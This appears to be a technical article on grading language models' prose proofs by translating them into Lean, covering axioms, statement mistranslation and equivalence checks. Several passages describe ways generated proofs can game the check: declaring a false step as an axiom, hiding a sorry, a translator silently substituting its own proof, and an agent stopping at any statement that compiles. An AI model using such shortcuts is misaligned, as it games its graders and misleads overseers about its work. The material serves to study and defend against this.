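# Checking informal model proofs by automatically translating them into Lean

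## What a Lean check can say about a proof written in prose

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. It can be used to grade proofs that a language model writes in prose. A second system translates the proof into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that can check every step of a derivation, and the result of the check serves as the grade for the prose. The method appeals to people who train and evaluate mathematical models because it is meant to keep fluent writing from influencing the grade. Lean's checker is hard to mislead, but it examines only the Lean file, so its result applies to the prose only if the translation has preserved what matters.

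### Why prose proofs are hard to grade

A program can easily grade a numerical answer by comparing it with a key, but a proof has no key, so someone has to read it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single wrong intermediate claim can make a proof unsound while the rest of the argument remains locally valid, with no visible sign of the error.

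The obvious remedy is to have a language model read the proof and grade it directly. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 48 proofs, made by planting errors by hand in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The paper measures agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 against the experts, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. The test is small, and planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own. The drop to 0.53 is still worrying, because a new theorem has no reference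 solution.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that the best of three inexpensive open models matched far more expensive models at passing or failing olympiad proofs when given a reference solution. But even under the strictest rule, which passed a proof only if all three inexpensive models passed it, human graders had failed about one in seven of the passing proofs. Human grades are imperfect too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) refers to the "unverifiable and often subjective nature" of natural-language proofs and mentions autoformalization as another way to check them.

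### A true claim with a bad proof

Models can reach a correct conclusion by bad reasoning. Siddhartha Gadgil, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, said as much about Google's mathematical model Minerva in Quanta Magazine's *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches*: it sometimes gave specious reasons for correct answers. A very small example has the same fault. The claim is that for every real number x, x² + 1 is greater than x. The proof offered for it runs:

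> x² ≥ x for every real x, so x² + 1 is greater than x.

The claim is true. Completing the square gives x² − x + 1 = (x − 1/2)² + 3/4, and since a square is never negative, the right-hand side is at least 3/4. So x² + 1 exceeds x by at least 3/4.

The proof is still wrong. Its first step fails for every x strictly between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, for example, the step would require 1/4 ≥ 1/2. The second half of the sentence does follow from the first, which is why the argument reads smoothly.

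### Lean, its kernel, its tactics and its library

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In the current version, Lean 4, the claim and a correct proof of it take two lines after the import:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem claim (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces an arbitrary real number `x`, and states the claim after the second colon. Everything after `by` is the proof. The term `sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)` proves that (x − 1/2)² is not negative, and the command `nlinarith` tries to derive the claim from the available facts. The fact about the square is enough, as the completed square shows.

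Such commands are called tactics. Each tactic call replaces the current goal with easier goals until none is left, as OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* explains. Tactics produce a proof term, a full derivation in Lean's core logic, which a small part of Lean called the kernel accepts or rejects. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness, since the kernel rejects any bad proof term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting the kernel implementation that checked it, but not the Lean compiler.

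The fact `sq_nonneg` comes from Mathlib, the community library of definitions and proved theorems on which most Lean proofs build. With Mathlib, a translator does not have to define the real numbers or prove that squares are not negative. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, notes that Mathlib typically changes many times a day and that code compiled on one machine may fail to compile on another with a different version. Some Lean files therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

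One more word of the language matters here. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and a file that contains it proves nothing at that point. It allows a translator to write down the faulty argument exactly as it stands:

```lean
theorem claim_as_written (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := by
  have step : x ^ 2 ≥ x := by
    sorry
  linarith
```

The keyword `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, gets from `step` to the conclusion without trouble. Lean compiles the file with a warning about the `sorry`. Nobody will ever replace that `sorry` with a proof, because the step is false, and Lean can confirm this too:

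```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 ≥ x := by
  intro h
  have bad := h (1 / 2)
  norm_num at bad
```

This proof assumes the step holds for all real numbers, applies it to 1/2, and uses `norm_num`, a tactic for arithmetic with concrete numbers, to derive a contradiction. A Lean statement counts as refuted if its negation has a proof, as the step's negation does here.

### The order of the procedure

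With these pieces the whole method comes down to five stages.

1. A language model receives a problem and writes a solution in prose. For the example, this supplies the informal statement about x² + 1 and the one-sentence informal proof.
2. A translator, usually another language model, writes the claim as a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. This is statement translation. Lean can already test whether the names exist and the types fit together, though it has no means of comparing the theorem with the prose.
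3. The translator then turns the written argument into Lean, ideally with one `have` for each written step, as in `claim_as_written`. This is proof translation. A cheaper variant ignores the written argument and asks an automatic prover for any proof of the statement.
4. Lean compiles the file, and the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
5. A rule converts the outcome into a grade. The simplest rule gives a pass to an accepted proof and a fail to everything else.

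When Lean rejects a file, the prose proof may still be correct, because the translator or prover may have failed. Acceptance is safer evidence, but "Lean accepted it" needs a more careful definition than it usually gets.

### What counts as a passed check

A file can compile without a single error and still rest on an unproved assumption. Lean allows users to declare axioms, and it does not ask whether they are true:

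```lean
axiom shortcut : ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 ≥ x

theorem claim_by_axiom (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := by
  linarith [shortcut x]
```

This is the faulty proof again, with the false step declared as an axiom. The kernel correctly accepts it because the theorem does follow from the axiom. Lean's *Axioms* warns that axioms can prove even false propositions, and explains that `sorry` works through an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The command `#print axioms claim_by_axiom` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For an ordinary Mathlib proof, the list should contain at most the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Here it would also include `shortcut`, so a grader should reject the file.

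A grader who skips this command can miss a `sorry`, because the blue double check marks beside a finished theorem in the editor appear even when an earlier result in the chain contains one, according to the Lean manual. The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to trick the user, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Training a model to produce files that pass gives it a strong incentive to find shortcuts, and the recommended defence is the same whether or not the model intends to deceive. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. `comparator` then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the trusted statement. Axiom's *verify_proof* similarly takes a statement that ends in `sorry` and a candidate proof, and tests whether the proof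 conforms to the statement.

Lean's kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). The bug had to be exploited deliberately, and nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have it. For everyday grading, kernel bugs are a minor concern compared with errors in the translation.

### Three claims that one check seems to settle

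Suppose, then, that a Lean file has passed with all these precautions. Three claims are now easy to run together:

- the theorem is true;
- a formal proof of the Lean statement exists;
- the informal proof is right.

The check establishes that a formal proof of the Lean statement exists. For this it is about as good as evidence gets in mathematics.

A Lean proof shows that the theorem in the prose is true if the Lean statement is also faithful, meaning that it states what the prose states. (A stronger Lean statement would also suffice, but translation errors can't be relied on to make the statement stronger.) The Lean manual distinguishes the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". A Topos Institute presentation on large-scale autoformalization (2026) lists "Is the formalization the same?" and "Ensuring the proof proves" as separate challenges.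 `comparator` does not detect mistakes in the Lean statement, because it takes that statement as trusted.

In the example, the translator could make a mistake as small as writing `(x : ℕ)` for `(x : ℝ)`, which makes x a natural number. The new theorem is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't establish the original claim about real numbers. Because x² ≥ x holds for every natural number, the faulty argument also becomes correct, and a step-by-step translation of it would pass Lean's check.

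A theorem's name also doesn't guarantee that its statement is the intended one. According to Lean community guidelines, anyone can define a complicated-looking statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something that has nothing to do with the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of certain famous theorems and conjectures against the mathematics. For anything else, the guidelines say that a Lean expert should confirm the match. The problem affects major results too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines. The proof also passed checkers that community members had built, but according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with de Moura, mathematicians were still debating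 whether it answers the original question.

A passed check is weakest as evidence for the remaining claim, that the informal proof is right. The theorem `claim` has a faithful statement and a complete proof, and it would satisfy `comparator`. But its proof uses the square of x − 1/2, which appears nowhere in the prose, and doesn't use x² ≥ x, which is all the prose offers. The Lean file would be the same if the model had written "this is obvious" or an unrelated paragraph, so a grader that relied on this check alone would pass the faulty proof and every other attempt at the problem.

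When an olympiad-style problem asks for a proof of a statement already known to be true, finding some Lean proof of that statement gives no information about the quality of a particular written answer. It does give information when the truth of the statement is in doubt, as with a conjecture, or when the model had to supply an answer that then became part of the Lean statement. In those cases the check can confirm the result, but not the reasoning that led to it.

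A Lean check tests the reasoning in a prose proof only if the Lean proof follows the same steps. `claim_as_written` does, and the `sorry` that nobody can fill is exactly at the bad step. But the kernel checks only the Lean code, so it can't enforce this match. A translator that can't prove a step can silently replace it with the completed square, and the Lean proof will then pass.

### Where the idea came from

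Proposals for checking mathematics by computer predate all of these tools. John McCarthy presented a paper on computer programs for checking mathematical proofs in 1961, and Donald Simon wrote a doctoral thesis in 1990 on checking number theory proofs in natural language. Christian Szegedy, then at Google Research, cited both in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out the programme that later work took up. He described an autoformalization system as an AI that learns to read natural-language content and turn it into a form that a machine can verify.

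One motive for automatic translation was the labor of formalizing proofs by hand. In a draft dated July 2019, Szegedy mentions that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took more than 20 person-years. He expects verifying existing and new mathematical papers to be among the first uses of automatic translation. He also sketches a naive design in which a translator proposes several formal versions of a statement, and a theorem prover tries to prove or refute each of them until one turns out to be correct and not trivial. He warns that if the filter on formal statements is too lax, mistranslations enter the training data and the translator gets steadily worse.

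Language models soon made the translation stage testable. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, a few worked examples and asked it to translate school competition problems into Isabelle, another proof assistant. They inspected 150 translations by hand, 50 each from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra, and judged 38 (25.3 per cent) perfect. The most common fault was that Codex failed to match an informal concept to its formal definition. For instance, it often missed that "the greatest possible value" corresponds to a function that Isabelle already has.

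Translations passed Isabelle's own checks much more often than they were correct. When Wu and colleagues translated 3,908 problems with the same prompts, 3,363 of the results, about 86 per cent, were syntactically correct. They had an automatic prover attempt these problems and trained it on the proofs it found, which raised its success rate on a standard benchmark from 29.9 to 35.2 per cent. A mistranslated problem does little harm in this kind of training, because a proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof to learn from, but it would be useless for grading somebody's solution.

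Wu and colleagues translated only statements, not written proofs, and Codex still soon failed on advanced mathematics. When asked to formalize the theorem that an arbitrary product of compact spaces is compact, it wrote a tidy Isabelle statement with the wrong kind of product, because it failed to distinguish products of topological spaces from products of numbers or sets.

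## Translating the statement and checking that it still means the same

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it can accept a proof of a theorem that differs from the one in the prose. This problem does not arise when a prover works from a fixed, trusted statement. But when a model translates the statement, it can make the theorem easier, harder or impossible to prove without triggering an error message.

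### Four common errors

In each pair below, the faithful translation comes first and the mistranslation follows. All eight statements compile.

A translator may drop a hypothesis. The claim here is that 0 ≤ a < b implies a² < b².

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hab : a < b) : a ^ 2 < b ^ 2 := by sorry
example (a b : ℝ) (hab : a < b) : a ^ 2 < b ^ 2 := by sorry
```

Without `ha` the statement is false, for instance at a = −1 and b = 0.

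It may change the domain. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FormalAlign*, take a school problem about a cone with base area 30 and height 6.5, whose volume is 65, and turn its real numbers into integers:

```lean
example (b h v : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 < b ∧ 0 < h ∧ 0 < v)
    (h₁ : v = 1 / 3 * (b * h)) (h₂ : b = 30) (h₃ : h = 13 / 2) :
    v = 65 := by sorry
example (b h v : ℤ) (h₀ : 0 < b ∧ 0 < h ∧ 0 < v)
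    (h₁ : v = 1 / 3 * (b * h)) (h₂ : b = 30) (h₃ : h = 13 / 2) :
    v = 65 := by sorry
```

Integer division in Lean rounds to an integer, so `1 / 3` is 0, and the hypotheses now require v to be both 0 and positive. No integers satisfy them, so the theorem is vacuously true, and it would stay true with any other number in place of 65.

Quantifiers may change places. The claim here is that the function x² is continuous at every real number.

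```lean
example : ∀ x : ℝ, ∀ ε > (0:ℝ), ∃ δ > (0:ℝ), ∀ y : ℝ,
    |y - x| < δ → |y ^ 2 - x ^ 2| < ε := by sorry
example : ∀ ε > (0:ℝ), ∃ δ > (0:ℝ), ∀ x y : ℝ,
    |y - x| < δ → |y ^ 2 - x ^ 2| < ε := by sorry
```

In the mistranslation a single δ has to work for every x. That is uniform continuity, which x² does not have.

The conclusion may also come out too weak. The claim here is that exactly one real number has cube 8.

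```lean
example : ∃! x : ℝ, x ^ 3 = 8 := by sorry
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x ^ 3 = 8 := by sorry
```

Without the exclamation mark the theorem only guarantees that such a number exists, and nobody has to prove that it is the only one.

These errors distort a grade in opposite directions. A dropped hypothesis or the swapped quantifiers make the Lean statement false, so a correct written proof will fail the check. With the integer cone or the missing uniqueness, the Lean statement is true and easy, so the check can pass without testing what the problem asked. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects on an exercise about proving that a sequence is arithmetic. One mistranslation lists the desired conclusion among the hypotheses, which makes the theorem trivial to prove. Another sums over `Finset.range n`, which runs from 0 to n − 1, instead of from 1 to n as in the problem, and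 this makes the theorem unprovable.

### Compiling and translating back

Compilation is the easiest test to run, but it catches only unknown names and mismatched types. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, used it as a filter on ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. They had GPT-4o write 50 translations of each exercise, discarded those that did not compile, and picked one of the rest automatically. The share of correct translations rose from 31.0 to 45.1 per cent, but more than half were still wrong.

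In back-translation, a model translates the Lean statement back into prose, and a model then judges whether this prose means the same as the original. Yu and colleagues tried this on Chinese university entrance problems whose Lean translations people had marked as right or wrong, and accepted a translation only if four runs agreed. Of the accepted translations, 93 per cent were right, but the test accepted only half of the right ones.

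Back-translation can also hide an error. A model that translates the integer version of the cone formula back into English will probably write "v is one third of b times h", which matches the original problem exactly. The English doesn't show the error, which comes from how Lean divides integers.

### Scoring the pair with a trained model

FormalAlign scores how well a Lean statement matches the prose. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, on two tasks at once. The first was to produce the Lean statement from the prose. The second was contrastive, and trained the model to give matching pairs of prose and Lean similar internal representations and mismatched pairs different ones.

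- Certainty is exp((1/n) · Σ log pⱼ), where pⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to the j-th of the n tokens of the Lean statement, given the prose and the tokens before it.
- Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the model's representations of the prose and of the Lean statement.

A problem and its Lean statement count as aligned if the average of their similarity and certainty scores exceeds 0.7. In one example, the problem asks how many "ligs" are worth 80 "lugs", and the Lean statement ends in `80 * c = 63` when it should end in `63 * a = 80 * c`. The similarity is 0.94 but the certainty is only 0.25, so the average of about 0.59 is below the threshold.

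The score worked well on statements from Mathlib, which also supplied the training data. Its precision (the share of accepted pairs that were correct) was 93.65 per cent and its recall (the share of correct pairs that were accepted) was 86.43 per cent. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, both fell to about 65 per cent. In a separate comparison, human experts judged 79.58 per cent of items correctly and FormalAlign 65.00 per cent, but the experts took about three hours for 80 items and the model took less than two minutes.

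The tests behind these figures also leave out important errors, such as dropped hypotheses and reordered quantifiers. Lu and colleagues made the wrong statements mechanically, by altering a constant, an exponent, an equality sign or a variable's type, by adding a variable, or by pairing the prose with a random statement. Adding a variable doesn't always create an error, since an extra real variable that the theorem never uses leaves its meaning unchanged. Certainty measures how predictable the Lean text is, so a faithful translation in an unusual form will tend to score low.

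### Asking a model to judge

A model judge compares the prose with the Lean statement and decides whether they match. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a plain judge accepted every correct translation, but only 73 per cent of the translations it accepted were correct. Their alternative, LeanScorer, splits the problem into its conditions and its conclusion, and a model labels each part as a match (worth 1), a minor inconsistency (0.5) or a major inconsistency (0). LeanScorer also checks for missing or added conditions.

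A formula called the Sugeno integral then combines the labels. It sorts them from worst to best and, for each label, forms a group from that label and every label after it. It then takes the smaller of the worst label's value and the group's weight, which is the group's share of all labels, with a deduction for minor inconsistencies. The largest result is the score. For example, with three matches and one minor inconsistency, the whole group gives min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5 and the three matches alone give min(1, 0.75) = 0.75. The score is 0.75, above the usual threshold of 0.6.

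According to the paper, a translation with a major inconsistency should fail, but the printed formula doesn't ensure this. With three matches and one major inconsistency, the matches alone still give 0.75, so an implementation has to enforce the rule separately.

LeanScorer reached 94 per cent precision and 89 per cent recall on the same marked translations, a much better balance than the plain judge or back-translation. It did less well on translations from another source, as a later comparison shows.

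### Proving two statements equivalent

If someone has written a trusted Lean version of the problem, Lean can compare a new translation with it. BEq, short for bidirectional extended definitional equivalence, states the new translation as a theorem with `sorry` for its proof and tries to derive the trusted version from it, then does the same in the other direction. It first runs `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that closes the goal, and then lets a language model attempt the proof with eleven permitted tactics. Poiroux and colleagues' variant, BEq+, replaces the model with a fixed sequence of tactics. The output is either "equivalent" or "not established", and a failed search doesn't show that the two statements differ.

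The search often fails. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) measured BEq on machine translations of miniF2F and ProofNet. On miniF2F, its precision was 98.28 per cent but its recall was 46.72 per cent. On ProofNet, its precision was 100 per cent but its recall was 16.33 per cent.

A stronger prover would find more proofs, but it would also break the test, because any two proved theorems imply each other:

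```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

Each underscore marks a hypothesis that the proof ignores. The equivalence is a valid theorem even though the primality of 5 has nothing to do with the square root of 2. This pair comes from *SemantEq* (2026), in which Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol try to prove both directions for 104 pairs of statements that they had judged not equivalent. It succeeded on 43 pairs with one of the four prompts and on 45 with another.

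This determines which of the four errors above BEq can catch. The dropped hypothesis and the swapped quantifiers make the statement false, and a true theorem never implies a false one, so these errors can't pass, however strong the prover. The statements with the integer cone and the missing uniqueness are still true, and a strong prover can prove each of them and its faithful counterpart without using one to prove the other.

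Li and colleagues therefore require a proof of equivalence to derive each statement from the other using only logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations or equivalences from the library, a change of variables, or a weakening such as dropping one half of an "and". A program checks the finished proof term for any other kind of step. The method rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs and accepted 330 of 407 equivalent ones under the best prompt. However, the labels depend partly on the method. The team changed 102 labels in one benchmark from equivalent to non-equivalent, and it reviewed 88 of these because its own programs had not accepted the pairs. On the original labels, a simpler version of the method with no language model also had higher recall than BEq+ (51.4 against 48.8 per cent) and made no false acceptances.

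*AIProver* (2026) scores the two directions of implication separately and gives half credit when only one is proved, so a translation that is provably too weak or too strong scores better than an unrelated one. All of these methods need a trusted reference, which a new problem doesn't come with.

### Beyond compilation: 227 textbook statements

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studies translation without reference translations, using 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. A translation passes if it compiles and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both grade its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

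In the first test, three reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, without seeing the automatic grades. The criterion agreed with the majority on 54 of them, or 91.5 per cent, and LeanScorer agreed on 45. The majority confirmed 44 of the 46 translations the criterion accepted but only 10 of the 13 it rejected. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76 to 91 per cent of cases, so no automatic judge could have matched all three.

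The table gives the results for eight systems as percentages of the statements. The "gap" is the share that compiled but did not meet the criterion, and the last column is the part of the gap made up of real translation errors.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
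| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |

Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer and StepFun-Formalizer are specialised translators, while the two provers are models for writing Lean proofs. Human reviewers identified the agent's real errors. For the other systems, Zhang and colleagues relied on a review by two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had found 47 of 57 errors that people had confirmed. Gemini's gap is small largely because most of its attempts didn't compile, so a small gap here doesn't indicate quality.

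The agent could look up names in Mathlib, get a draft from Herald, and use Lean's error messages to try again. The error messages had the largest effect. With error messages as its only tool, GPT-5.2 produced 203 translations that compiled, up from 54, and 127 that were accepted, up from 45. But the number that compiled without being accepted also rose, from 9 to 76, because a run ended as soon as Lean reported success, so the model could stop at any statement that compiled, whatever it meant. Across the versions with error messages, the criterion accepted 82.9 per cent of translations from runs of one or two steps and 11.5 per cent from runs of 19 to 24. Harder statements take longer, which must explain part of the difference, but there is still reason to look closely at a translation that needed many repairs.

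Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compiled 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 per cent for each model and rejected 54 compiling translations in all. The two-model review classified 4 of those 54 as translation errors. It attributed 32 to errors by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to both. Lean also exposed some of the judge's errors by proving the two statements equivalent in nine pairs of translations to which GPT-5.2 had given different verdicts. In one pair, the two translations were textually identical but received grades of 10 and 2.

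This pattern has a simple arithmetical cause. Suppose a fraction e of a system's compiling translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a fraction f of the right ones and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

When f and m are both 10 per cent and the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are real errors. If the translator is wrong 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent of rejections are. A rejection is therefore much weaker evidence of an error when the translator is good, and penalising every rejected translation in training would then mostly punish correct ones.

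The 4 in 54 is still not an error rate for the new models, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, the review misses about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 helped judge its own work. The textbooks are public, so both models may also have seen them in training. It seems safe to conclude that current models translate textbook statements far better than those of a year ago, but their error rate is unknown.

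### A matrix group that contains only zero

One statement from the algebra text reads, in short: let G be a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses (a matrix group); prove that G contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation had this form:

```lean
theorem identity_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
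    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    (1 : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) ∈ G := by sorry
```

Every phrase of the problem has a counterpart in the Lean statement, so a reader comparing the two line by line will find nothing missing. But `A⁻¹` has a different meaning in Lean. On paper, only an invertible matrix has an inverse, so "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G is invertible. Mathlib defines `A⁻¹` for every square matrix and sets it to 0 when A isn't invertible.

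Now let G contain only the zero matrix. G is nonempty, 0 · 0 = 0 is in it, and `0⁻¹`, which is 0, is in it too. All the hypotheses hold, but for n ≥ 1 the identity matrix is not in G, so the theorem is false.

The textbook proof takes any A in G, notes that A⁻¹ is in G, and concludes that A·A⁻¹ = I is in G. A faithful translation of that proof would fail at `A * A⁻¹ = 1`, and a grader who saw only the failed check would mark down a correct argument. Adding the hypothesis `(hunit : ∀ A ∈ G, IsUnit A)` fixes this by requiring every matrix in G to be invertible.

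GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. Like the integer cone error, this one comes from a library convention that differs from ordinary usage. The clearest error by Opus 5.5 has the same source. The model set out to count group structures up to isomorphism, but in the statement it wrote, Lean compares them using its default multiplication on the set of n elements, which makes the claim false for n = 4.

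### When a person fixes the statement first

A person can instead write or approve the Lean statement before grading starts, so that the translator cannot change it. `comparator` can then check every submitted proof against that statement, and all solutions to a problem are graded on the same theorem. If the translator writes the statements, two solutions to the same problem may be checked against different theorems, so their grades would not be comparable.

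People make these errors too. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 Lean 4 statements in ProofNet (31.8 per cent), although people had written the originals. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes similar errors in a collection of Erdős problems, including a condition m ≠ 0 where the problem needed n ≠ 0. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the human majority accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful, including one that lacked the hypothesis a ≤ b. An error in a reference statement is worse than an error in a single translation because it affects the grade of every solution to the problem.

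The amount of expert work depends on the number of different problems, not on the number of proofs. To grade ten thousand attempts at fifty olympiad problems, an expert has to prepare only fifty statements, which takes a few days at most. Training requires a much larger variety of problems. Yu and colleagues trained their translator on about 32,000. The experts in the FormalAlign study checked 80 items in three hours, and at that speed, reading 32,000 statements once would take 1,200 hours. The items in that study were mostly short, and the experts only had to check them. Research-level definitions take longer, and few people are qualified to write them.

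A mixed procedure takes less work. A model writes one statement per problem, other programs test it, and a person checks only the doubtful cases. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes a model audit of this kind. The model is instructed to compare the Lean statement, including any definitions it relies on, with the published paper, and the prompt suggests proving or disproving special cases.

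Lean is well suited to such tests, and they would catch most of the errors in this section. Searching for a counterexample catches the dropped hypothesis, the swapped quantifiers and the matrix group error. Trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses catches the integer cone error. Neither test catches the missing uniqueness claim, because the weaker theorem is true and its hypotheses are consistent, so someone still has to compare it with the problem.

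Even a perfect Lean statement of the theorem covers only the final claim. A written proof also makes intermediate claims, which nobody can translate into Lean before the proof exists, and a translator can get each of them wrong in the same ways as the theorem statement.

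## Translating the argument: whole proofs, single steps and dependency graphs

A model can translate a written argument into Lean in two basic ways. In whole-proof translation, it reads the complete text and writes one Lean theorem with its proof. In step translation, it splits the text into steps and states each one as a lemma. A prover then tries to prove each lemma separately, and a final stage combines the lemmas into a proof of the theorem.

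### One Lean proof for the whole text

Whole-proof translation needs only one prompt, and if the file doesn't compile, the model can try again using Lean's error messages. But repeated correction can push the model towards a file that compiles without following the prose proof. For the faulty proof that x² + 1 > x, only `claim`, which completes the square, compiles without a `sorry`, so correction favors `claim` over `claim_as_written`.

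Early work used proofs mainly to improve the translation of statements. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) released FormL4, a dataset of about 17,000 examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced most of them by translating theorems and proofs from Mathlib into prose. Four Lean experts checked 60 of these translations and judged 72 per cent successful. On the test sets, GPT-4o produced a theorem and proof that compiled in under 6 per cent of cases, while a small model trained on FormL4 reached 27 to 36 per cent.

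The proofs were included to expose bad statements, since a proof often breaks when the statement it proves is wrong. Human reviewers scored 60 translations whose statements all compiled on their own. The statements averaged 0.75 when the attached proof also compiled and 0.50 when it did not.

Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *ProofBridge*, translate theorem and proof together and help the model by showing it similar Lean proofs. To find these, they train two encoders that turn texts into vectors of 512 numbers. One encoder reads the prose. The other reads a Lean proof as a sequence of proof states, which are the goals still open after each tactic. Training uses batches of n matching pairs. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between prose i and Lean proof j, training reduces

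−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

averaged over i, along with the same expression with prose and Lean exchanged. The value is small when a prose proof lies much closer to its own Lean version than to the others in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.07, makes the closest wrong matches count most.

The data are 38,951 competition problems, each with an informal proof and a Lean proof. The search ranked the correct Lean proof first for 52.8 per cent of the 3,895 pairs kept out of training, compared with 46.8 per cent for a general text encoder about 32 times as large.

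For a new problem, the system retrieves the five nearest Lean proofs and passes them to Kimina-Prover, a 1.7-billion-parameter prover that Jana and colleagues fine-tuned for translation. Lean then compiles the output, and a model judge compares the Lean theorem with the prose theorem. Any errors or mismatches go back to the translator, up to five times. The table gives the percentage of the 244 miniF2F test problems for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

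| System | Theorem and proof compiled | Also had the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B, no examples | 75.00 | 40.16 |
| Fine-tuned, retrieval only at test time | 78.69 | 34.84 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieved proofs | 89.75 | 55.33 |
| The same with the repair loop | 95.49 | 62.70 |

The complete system scored 32.79 and 16.39 with a single attempt. Retrieval during training clearly helps. But Jana and colleagues judge a translated theorem by looking for a Lean proof that it is equivalent to a reference theorem, and they don't compare the arguments. A system could therefore replace every written proof with its own without lowering its score. The training data also give little practice in following an independent author, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prose proofs from the Lean ones, using solution sketches for about two thirds of them.

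### One lemma per step

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) splits a proof in the simplest way, sentence by sentence. It translates each sentence into Isabelle, checks it together with the sentences already verified, and redoes only that sentence if the check fails. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems with correct solutions, a small model verified 6.10 per cent of solutions this way in one attempt, against 5.30 per cent when it translated whole solutions. With up to ten retries for each failed step, the figure rose to 27.9 per cent.

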